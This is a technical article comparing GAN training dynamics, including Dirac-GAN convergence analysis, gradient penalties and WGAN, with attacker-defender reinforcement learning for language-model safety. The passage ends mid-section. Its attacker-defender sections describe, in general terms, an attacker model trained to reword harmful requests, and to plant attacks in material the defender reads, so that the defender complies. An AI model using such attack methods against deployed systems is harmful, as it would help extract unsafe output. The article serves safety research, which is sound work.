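# GAN training dynamics as an analogy for attacker-defender training of language models

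## GANs, attacker-defender training and the comparison between them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks learn by competing. The generator produces artificial data, most often images, and the discriminator learns to tell it from real data. The generator uses the discriminator's output to improve. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) described GANs as one of the dominant ways to generate realistic images, but noted that their training often failed to converge.

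Attacker-defender training is a newer practice that uses language models, the systems behind chatbots. An attacker learns to write prompts that make another model misbehave, and a defender learns to respond to those prompts safely and usefully. Researchers often compare this to a GAN because both train two networks against each other. If the comparison is a good one, a decade of work on why GANs fail bears directly on how developers make language models safe, but the warnings and remedies from that work may not carry over if the similarity is only loose.

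### The game between generator and discriminator

The generator $G$ turns noise, a vector $z$ of random numbers, into a sample $G(z)$. The distribution of its samples is $p_g$, and the distribution of the real data is $p_{\text{data}}$. The discriminator $D$ takes any sample $x$ and estimates the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, with each side improving because the other does.

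A single objective covers both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples values near 0. Training moves the discriminator's parameters up this objective and the generator's parameters down it, which is called gradient descent-ascent. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A discriminator that returns one half for every sample scores $-\log 4$, about −1.39, and a perfect one scores 0.

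Now hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. At each point $x$ the objective contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

If a certain kind of image turns up three times as often in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator returns 0.75 for it. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone:

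$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is defined using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over samples from $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their even mixture. It cannot exceed $\log 2$, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. So the generator does best against an optimal discriminator by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then cannot tell real samples from generated ones and returns one half everywhere.

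That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, explained that GANs need this concept because each network's loss depends on both networks' parameters, but each network can update only its own. Training therefore has to find an equilibrium instead of a minimum. He regarded this as the main new disadvantage of GANs, since equilibria are harder to find.

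Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches the equilibrium under two idealised conditions: the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the updates act directly on the generator's distribution $p_g$. Real training updates a network's weights instead, and the convexity that the proof depends on no longer holds. They also did not train the discriminator to its optimum. Their algorithm allows $k$ discriminator steps for each generator step, and in their experiments they set $k$ to 1, which requires the least computation.

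### When the discriminator is too good

Training the discriminator as close to its optimum as possible before each generator update makes training worse in practice, although the theory seems to favor it. This is partly due to the shape of the loss. Early in training, the generated samples are poor, and the discriminator gives them values near 0. The generator is trained to minimize $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, and that curve is almost flat there.

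The discriminator computes a raw score $a$ and converts it into a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$. A fake with $D = 0.01$ therefore produces only one percent of the maximum training signal, although it is the sample that most needs correcting.

The original paper already proposed a remedy, which is to have the generator raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. The slope is then $1-D$, or 0.99 for the same fake. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss and the original the saturating one. Both have the same fixed point. Goodfellow acknowledged that the change is a heuristic, made only to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing. The change also means that the game is no longer zero-sum, which is relevant to the objection that the analogy fails because attacker-defender training is not zero-sum.

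*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed that the problem goes deeper than the loss. Real images occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and so do generated ones, because the generator usually builds them from a much shorter vector of noise. Two such thin sets almost never overlap in more than a negligible part, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. That discriminator has zero gradient almost everywhere on both sets, which leaves the generator with no signal to learn from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close the two sets are.

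They tested this on an image GAN after 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data, each time freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were already remarkably good. With the saturating loss, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in the best case after 4,000 discriminator steps. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and updates made with it visibly damaged the samples.

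The second result also has an explanation. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, against an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss has the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$. Lowering the KL term pulls the two distributions together, but lowering the $-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ term pushes them apart, which Gui, Sun and colleagues (2020) call contradictory in *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks*. These findings led to the practical advice to keep the two networks evenly matched as they improve, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) still gives.

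### Training an attacker against a defender

A language model that has learned to refuse a fixed list of harmful requests often complies when somebody rewords them. Training it on a new list doesn't solve the problem, because those requests can be reworded too. Attacker-defender training gives the model an opponent that continuously produces new rewordings.

1. A program draws a seed request from a dataset. In the system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the seed may be harmful (a program to delete government files) or a harmless lookalike (a program to read public ones).
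2. The attacker rewrites the seed as an attack prompt, keeping the intent but changing the appearance.
3. The defender receives the attack prompt and writes a response.
4. A judge, usually another language model or a classifier, scores the response.
5. The training algorithm uses the scores to update each model, rewarding the attacker for a failure by the defender and the defender for a good response.

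The harmless seeds matter. Without them a defender could earn full marks by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues have a single model play both attacker and defender, while Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI mostly place the attack in material that the defender reads while working, such as a search result. They reward the defender for finishing its original task as well as for resisting the attack.

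The update in step 5 cannot work as it does in a GAN. There, a derivative passes from the discriminator's output through the sample and into the generator's weights. A language model produces tokens (words or pieces of words) by sampling, and a token cannot shift by a small amount. Goodfellow listed this as a limit of the standard GAN, whose generator cannot have discrete outputs. The usual way round it is a policy gradient, a method that needs only sampled outputs and their scores. Write $\pi_\theta(o\,|\,q)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives output $o$ to input $q$, and $R(q,o)$ for the score. Then

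$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(q,o)] = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\,|\,q)]$$

The derivative on the right involves only the model's probabilities. $R$ is used only as a number, so the judge can be anything that returns a number. The update makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its score.

Raw scores make for noisy updates, because a score of 0.6 means little until one knows what is normal for that input. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, supplies the comparison by sampling a group of outputs for the same input. Output $i$, with score $r_i$, gets the advantage

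$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

which replaces $R$ in the update. A further rule, clipping, limits how much credit an output can earn from a large change in its probability. Earlier methods estimated the normal score with an additional network, often as large as the model itself. GRPO saves that memory but, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, often runs with far more samples per prompt.

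If an attacker writes four prompts for one seed and only one succeeds, scoring 1 while the others score 0, the success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every score equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from that seed. A GAN generator facing a perfect discriminator also loses its gradient, but it does so because the discriminator is flat around each sample. The attacker has no gradient only because no prompt in the group happened to score better than the rest, and one lucky success restores it.

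The last ingredient is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[R(q,o) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\,|\,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\,|\,q)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm over outputs is the KL divergence defined earlier, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues apply the penalty to both players, partly to keep their output readable. The original GAN objective has no term that keeps either network close to its starting point.

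### The comparison as people make it

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), states the analogy plainly. Their system, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker and a defender with GRPO. A judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful request. The attacker's reward includes this score, $\mathcal{A}$, and on harmful requests the defender's reward is $1-\mathcal{A}$. The score thus links the two models "with opposing signs, analogous to the generator-discriminator dynamic in GANs".

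This claim is true, but only of one shared quantity that one model pushes up and the other pushes down. The rest of the reward scheme is less symmetrical, since the attacker is also rewarded for coherent, on-topic prompts and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. Liu and colleagues come closer to the GAN's form by writing the whole game as a min-max problem over a single reward. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt is safe, as measured by the reward model. Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum form because they consider the two models' aims distinct and not perfectly opposed.

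Put side by side, the proposed counterparts are these:

| | GAN | Attacker-defender training |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Generator and discriminator | Attacker (as generator) and defender (as discriminator) |
| Samples | Images or other data made from noise | Attack prompts made from seed requests |
| Payoff | Computed from the discriminator's output on real and generated samples | Computed from a judge's score of the defender's response |
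| Equilibrium | Generated samples match the data; the discriminator returns ½ everywhere | The defender responds safely to every prompt, by the judge's measure |

Two of these pairings are only approximate. The defender takes the discriminator's place, but it writes text, while a discriminator returns a single number whose gradient shows the generator how to change its sample. Goodfellow suggested that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because it estimates how the real and generated distributions differ and provides that estimate to the generator. A defender's response gives the attacker no such gradient. The defender also has to answer people's questions, and it is usually the model that developers set out to improve, whereas in a GAN that model is the generator.

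The payoff also fits loosely, because it depends on a separate judge. In a GAN, a sample's label records whether it came from the dataset or the generator, so the discriminator always learns from correct labels. A response's source doesn't show whether it is harmful, so a judge has to assess it, and any mistake the judge makes affects the payoff. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the language model GPT-4.1 as judge, and *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), a similar method for models that also take images, uses an independent safety evaluation model.

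Goodfellow once described the generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", strange because the generator receives the gradient of its reward as well as the reward, and because the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. An attacker doesn't receive this gradient, but its reward also keeps changing, even under a fixed judge, because a prompt that worked against an earlier defender may fail against the current one. The vanishing gradients that Arjovsky and Bottou analysed occur in the gradient that the generator receives through the discriminator, which the attacker lacks. The oscillation that Mescheder and colleagues studied arises when two players keep reacting to each other, as attackers and defenders also do.

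## The Dirac-GAN, where gradient training circles its equilibrium

Two players that keep reacting to each other may never reach an equilibrium, even if the game has exactly one and each player adjusts only one number. Mescheder and colleagues showed this with the Dirac-GAN, a GAN small enough to solve by hand. It is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

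### A GAN with two parameters

The real data consist of the number 0, over and over. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, so it matches the data exactly when $\theta = 0$. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D_\psi(x) = \psi x$, and its only parameter is the slope $\psi$. Its output is a raw score instead of a probability, and in this notation a higher score means that a sample looks more like a generated one. The objective is

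$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The generator lowers $L$ and the discriminator raises it. This choice of $f$ gives the original GAN loss. The first term of $L$ comes from the generated sample and the second from the real one, whose score is $\psi \cdot 0 = 0$ for any slope $\psi$. We will need $f'(0) = 1/2$ and $f''(0) = -1/4$ later.

A straight line is as good a discriminator here as any other function, because it can separate any two distinct points. Maximizing $L$ over $\psi$ gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence again, up to constants. So if training fails, the cause is not that the discriminator is too simple.

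Moving $\theta$ down the objective and $\psi$ up it gives the gradient field

$$v(\theta,\psi) = \begin{pmatrix} -\partial L/\partial\theta \\ \partial L/\partial\psi \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -f'(\theta\psi)\,\psi \\ f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $f'$ is never zero, the field vanishes only at $\theta = \psi = 0$, which is the unique Nash equilibrium. There the generator matches the data, the discriminator is flat, and $L = 2f(0) = -\log 4$, the value for any discriminator that cannot tell real from generated samples.

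The behavior near the equilibrium depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $v$:

$$v'(0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda$ describe the motion. A negative real part means the distance to the equilibrium shrinks, a positive real part means it grows, and a nonzero imaginary part means rotation. If all real parts are negative, training that starts close enough to the equilibrium, with a small enough learning rate, converges to it, which is called local convergence. Here the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + f'(0)^2 = 0$, so $\lambda = \pm f'(0)\,i$. Both real parts are zero, so the motion is pure rotation.

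Zero real parts do not quite settle the matter, because the terms that the linear approximation ignores could still pull training inward slowly. A conserved quantity rules that out. With infinitely small steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2+\psi^2\right) = 2\theta\cdot(-f'(\theta\psi)\psi) + 2\psi\cdot f'(\theta\psi)\theta = 0$$

The two parameters therefore stay on a circle around the equilibrium forever, and the radius is whatever it was at the start.

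### Why the generator overshoots

Suppose that training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator is flat, so the generator has no gradient at first, but the discriminator does, and its slope starts to rise. The slope then drives the generator toward 0. The slope keeps rising as long as $\theta$ is positive, so it peaks at $\psi = 1$ just as the generator reaches the data, and the generator overshoots. Once $\theta$ is negative, the slope begins to fall, and by the time it is back at zero the generator has reached $-1$. The same thing then happens in the other direction.

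At $\theta = 0$ the real and generated samples coincide, and every line through the origin gives both of them a score of 0. The discriminator's loss there doesn't depend on its slope, so no gradient flattens a steep one. As a result, the generator receives its strongest signal when it should receive none. This failure differs from the vanishing gradients that Arjovsky and Bottou found, where the generator received no signal when it was far from the data.

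Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in large GANs. A discriminator can slope steeply in the directions that lead off the thin set of real images. No real images lie in those directions, so nothing corrects the slope even when the generator is exactly right.

The non-saturating loss hardly helps. It has the same eigenvalues, $\pm f'(0)\,i$, but with infinitely small steps the higher-order terms now pull the parameters toward the equilibrium. Their distance from it falls roughly as $\sqrt{8/t}$ with training time $t$, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

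### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Real training takes steps of finite size. In simultaneous updates, both players compute their gradients at the same point and then move together. With learning rate $h$,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\theta_k$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$\theta_{k+1}^2 + \psi_{k+1}^2 = \left(1 + h^2 f'(\theta_k\psi_k)^2\right)\left(\theta_k^2+\psi_k^2\right)$$

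so every step increases the distance from the equilibrium. The geometry is simple: each step follows a tangent to the circle, and a tangent leads outside it. Near the equilibrium the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$ per step. For $h = 0.1$ this is about 1.00125, which looks harmless, but a full turn takes about 126 steps and ends 17% further out. With $h = 0.01$ a turn takes about 1,257 steps and ends 1.6% further out. A smaller learning rate slows the divergence without ever stopping it.

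*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (2021) traces this growth to the interaction between the two players' gradients over a finite step. Adding loss terms that cancel this interaction stabilized the Dirac-GAN under simultaneous updates.

In alternating updates the generator moves first, and the discriminator computes its gradient from the generator's new position. Near the equilibrium, one round multiplies the parameters by

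$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ hf'(0) & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -hf'(0) \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -hf'(0) \\ hf'(0) & 1-h^2f'(0)^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each factor on the left has determinant 1, so the product does too, and a round of alternating updates preserves area. For simultaneous updates the determinant is $1 + h^2f'(0)^2$, so area grows. The eigenvalues of the alternating matrix have absolute value 1 as long as $hf'(0) \le 2$, which here allows any learning rate up to 4. In simulation, Mescheder and colleagues saw the parameters go round a stable closed cycle with no sign of convergence.

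*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) identifies alternating updates with leapfrog integration, a method from a family that physicists use to compute planetary orbits over long periods. A good method for orbits should neither lose nor gain energy, but that is the wrong property for a training algorithm that should come to rest. Circling the equilibrium is still much better than spiralling away from it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that practitioners widely prefer alternating updates for GANs, although most of the theory concerns simultaneous ones.

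Giving the discriminator more steps per round, as the original GAN algorithm allows, doesn't break the cycle either. With $n_g$ generator steps and $n_d$ discriminator steps, the eigenvalues depend only on $\sqrt{n_g n_d}\,hf'(0)$. Five discriminator steps make the rotation faster and stretch the circle into an ellipse. This is relevant when developers choose how many updates an attacker or a defender gets before the other moves.

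### A penalty that damps the rotation

The discriminator needs a reason to flatten its slope once the generator has arrived. A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies one by charging the discriminator for any slope at all. For the Dirac-GAN the charge is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Subtracting it from the discriminator's objective adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's gradient, and the Jacobian at the equilibrium becomes

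$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues now solve $\lambda^2 + \gamma\lambda + f'(0)^2 = 0$:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive $\gamma$, so training converges locally. Below the critical value $\gamma = 2|f'(0)|$, which is 1 here, the square root is imaginary and the parameters spiral inward. The rotation disappears at the critical value.

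| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Change in distance per step, simultaneous updates, $h = 0.1$ | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | × 1.00125 | Slow outward spiral |
| 0.2 | $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | × 0.991 | Inward spiral |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | × 0.95 in the long run | Direct approach |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, one turn around the equilibrium reduces the distance from it to about a third. With $\gamma = 1$, the distance eventually halves about every 14 steps. A stronger penalty can slow convergence. At $\gamma = 2$ the eigenvalues are about $-0.13$ and $-1.87$, and the one closer to zero makes the final approach slower than at $\gamma = 1$, because an almost flat discriminator gives the generator little gradient to follow. With simultaneous updates, $\gamma$ must exceed $hf'(0)^2$, or 0.025 at this learning rate, to overcome the outward drift.

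An older technique, instance noise, does the same job differently. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both real and generated samples. The samples now spread out and overlap, so a sloping discriminator makes mistakes on both kinds, and its own loss pushes it back toward flat. The eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = f''(0)\sigma^2 \pm \sqrt{f''(0)^2\sigma^4 - f'(0)^2}$$

which are exactly those of a gradient penalty with $\gamma = \sigma^2/2$. The resemblance is no accident, since the zero-centred penalty was originally an approximation to instance noise.

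A full-sized discriminator has a different slope at every input, so one has to decide where to measure it. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple versions:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

$R_1$ measures the slope at real samples and $R_2$ at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN both equal $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty gives local convergence if the generator can reproduce the data, the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and some regularity conditions hold. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, unpenalized training soon collapsed to a few kinds of image, while training with $R_1$ remained stable.

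The proof applies only near the equilibrium, and training starts far from it. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, found that training with $R_1$ alone diverged early on a test with 1,000 kinds of image, because the discriminator's gradient exploded on generated samples. Using $R_1$ and $R_2$ together prevented this.

### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues sorted the methods of the time by whether they converge locally, considering two cases separately. In the first, the real and generated distributions both have densities, so they are spread over the whole space in which the samples lie. In the second, the distributions may lie on thinner sets, as images and the two points of the Dirac-GAN do.

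| Method | What it changes | Converges when both distributions have a density | Converges in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized GAN | Nothing | Yes | No |
| WGAN | Measures distance differently and limits the discriminator's slope | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the discriminator's slope toward a fixed positive value | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Also uses a penalty that is not centred on zero | Yes | No |
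| Instance noise | Blurs real and generated samples | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimization | Penalizes the size of both players' parameter gradients | Yes | Yes |
| $R_1$ | Penalizes slope at real samples | Yes | Yes |
| $R_2$ | Penalizes slope at generated samples | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the method converges under suitable assumptions, and "no" means that convergence is not guaranteed. The entries for the two Wasserstein methods are surprising because researchers designed those methods to make training stable.

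The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum until two thin distributions meet, so the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces it with the earth-mover distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability mass moved times the distance it moves. For points at $\theta$ and 0 the distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the generator approaches 0. To estimate the distance, the discriminator maximizes the difference between its average scores on real and generated samples, with its slope limited to 1.

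This works if the discriminator is at its optimum before every generator step. In the Dirac-GAN, the best slope is 1 when $\theta$ is positive and $-1$ when $\theta$ is negative, so the discriminator has to switch from one to the other as the generator crosses 0. But the discriminator's gradient is $\theta$, which is tiny near the crossing, so a fixed number of discriminator steps cannot make the switch in time, and the generator overshoots as before.

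The first WGANs limited the slope by clipping every weight of the discriminator to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipping pushed weights to the ends of the range and produced discriminators that were far too simple. Their replacement, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty

$$\lambda_{\text{GP}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\| - 1)^2\right]$$

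where $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one, and $\lambda_{\text{GP}}$ is 10 in all their experiments. The target of 1 comes from a theorem: an optimal WGAN discriminator has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join matched real and generated samples.

That theorem describes two distributions that are still apart. When they coincide, the equilibrium discriminator is flat, and the penalty pushes its slope away from zero. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty, with the same factor as before, is $\frac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$. It changes the slope by about $h\gamma$ at every step, however close the parameters are to the equilibrium, so they cannot converge. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation.

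*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposed penalizing only slopes above 1, and found training more stable with this one-sided penalty. In the Dirac-GAN, it would not push the discriminator's slope away from zero, as the two-sided penalty does. But it would not damp the circling near the equilibrium either, because the slope there is below 1 and the penalty is zero.

Yet WGAN-GP was a practical advance. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet images, with WGAN-GP and with the standard GAN loss. They counted a run as successful if its inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures and WGAN-GP alone succeeded on another 147. The standard GAN never succeeded where WGAN-GP failed.

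Mescheder and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither proved. WGAN-GP may circle so close to the equilibrium that the images are good anyway. Padala and Gujar (2018) similarly note in their survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, that a GAN can produce realistic images while its loss diverges. Large discriminators may also have stable equilibria that a straight line lacks. If the Dirac-GAN's discriminator is $\psi_1x^2 + \psi_2x$, it can form a parabola with its lowest point at the data, and training then moves any generator that strays back to that point. On simple two-dimensional data, both WGAN-GP and unregularized training ended in solutions of this kind.

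The Dirac-GAN converges without any penalty if the discriminator's shape changes slightly, from a straight line to the curve $\psi e^x$. This curve has height $\psi$ at the data point, so any nonzero $\psi$ gives the real sample the wrong score, and the ordinary loss corrects it. The eigenvalues are $-0.25 \pm 0.43i$, the same as for the straight line with $\gamma = 0.5$. The Dirac-GAN proves that gradient training can fail to converge to an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how often large networks fail for this reason.

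### Two convergence proofs that the example escapes

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had proved that ordinary GAN training converges near a good equilibrium. There is no contradiction, and comparing the results shows where damping comes from. Writing $\nabla_\psi D$ for the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to its parameters, they found that the discriminator's own block of the Jacobian is

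$$2f''(0)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\nabla_\psi D(x)\,\nabla_\psi D(x)^{\mathsf T}\right]$$

This corresponds to $-\gamma$. Because $f''(0)$ is negative, it damps the rotation whenever changes in the discriminator's parameters alter its scores on real data. In the Dirac-GAN, the damping is exactly zero because $\nabla_\psi D(x) = x$ and the only real sample is $x = 0$.

Their proof excludes this case by assuming that generators near the equilibrium produce samples in exactly the same region as the real data. That fails here because a generator at 0.01 and data at 0 have no point in common. One of their examples satisfies the assumption better. It has real data spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, a generator that only scales its noise, and the discriminator $\psi x^2$. The ordinary GAN converges in this example, with eigenvalues whose real part is $-0.05$. The WGAN still circles,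 because its $f$ is a straight line and so $f''(0) = 0$.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that real images are closer to the Dirac-GAN case, and that a little spread in the data hardly helps. Adding instance noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is equivalent to giving the data and generated samples that spread, and simultaneous updates then converge only if the learning rate is below $2\sigma^2$. With a spread of 0.1 the limit is 0.02, and with a spread of 0.01 it is 0.0002. The theorem still holds, but the learning rates it requires become too small to use as the spread shrinks.

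Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) instead gave the two networks separate learning rates in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator has time to converge for each version of it, so the generator in effect trains against an optimal discriminator. They proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, assuming that the discriminator has a stable optimum for each generator and that this optimum varies smoothly as the generator changes.

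The Dirac-GAN has no such optimum. Whenever $\theta \neq 0$, a steeper slope is better for the discriminator, so the best slope is infinite. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning rates for the two networks and saw no convergence. A short calculation shows why. With constant rates $a$ for the generator and $b$ for the discriminator, and very small steps, $b\theta^2 + a\psi^2$ stays constant, so the parameters follow an ellipse instead of a circle.

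Separate learning rates did help in practice. Heusel and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better ones. The FID of a standard image GAN fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. But the theorem only partly explains these gains, because the generator had the higher learning rate in these runs, which seems to be the opposite of what the theorem assumes. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. That may well be right, but it means the rates have to be chosen by trial and error.

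### What a penalty on the input gradient presupposes

For the Dirac-GAN, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ both penalizes how steeply the score changes with the input and pulls the parameter $\psi$ toward 0. In a large network these are different effects, and only the pull has an obvious counterpart in attacker-defender training, the KL penalty.

A gradient penalty pulls the discriminator toward its equilibrium, whereas a KL penalty pulls a model toward its starting point. If the penalty in the Dirac-GAN is changed to $\frac{\gamma}{2}(\psi-\psi_0)^2$, where $\psi_0$ is the starting slope, the rotation still dies down, but the generator comes to rest at $\theta = -\gamma\psi_0/f'(0)$ instead of 0. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\psi_0 = 1$, it stops at $-0.4$. This is only a rough guide, because a KL penalty acts on the probabilities of outputs and not on a single weight, but it suggests that such a penalty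 could stabilize training while displacing the equilibrium.

Other fixes also don't need a gradient with respect to the input. Consensus optimization needs only the gradients with respect to the two players' parameters, although it can create false equilibria in deep networks. Optimistic updates change the update step but not the loss.

$R_1$, $R_2$ and WGAN-GP's penalty all contain $\nabla_x D(x)$, which measures how fast the score changes as the sample changes slightly. This makes sense for images, since a pixel can become slightly brighter and the result is still an image. WGAN-GP also computes this gradient at blends of a real and a generated image. Prompts can't be varied or blended in this way because they are made of discrete tokens.

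Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN on text without sampling characters. Their generator turned noise directly into a sequence of 32 vectors, one for each character. These vectors can vary continuously, so the penalty was well defined. An attacker that samples its prompt token by token has no such intermediate outputs. One could still compute a gradient with respect to the vectors that represent each token inside the defender or the judge, but nearly all the points around such a vector correspond to no token, so the attacker could never send them.

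## The bilinear game and optimistic updates

Unlike a gradient penalty, a remedy that changes how the players step doesn't need samples that vary continuously, so it could in principle apply to an attacker and a defender as well as to a GAN. The simplest game for studying such remedies is

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. The game is bilinear, meaning that the payoff is linear in each player's number when the other's is fixed. The Dirac-GAN becomes this game if its $f$ is linear, and the players circle the equilibrium in the same way.

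### Stepping with the next gradient

Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$ is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta x_k$$

As in the Dirac-GAN, each step increases the distance from the equilibrium, and here it multiplies the squared distance $x^2 + y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005, per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

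Suppose instead that each player could use the gradient at the point where both are about to land:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta y_{k+1}, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta x_{k+1}$$

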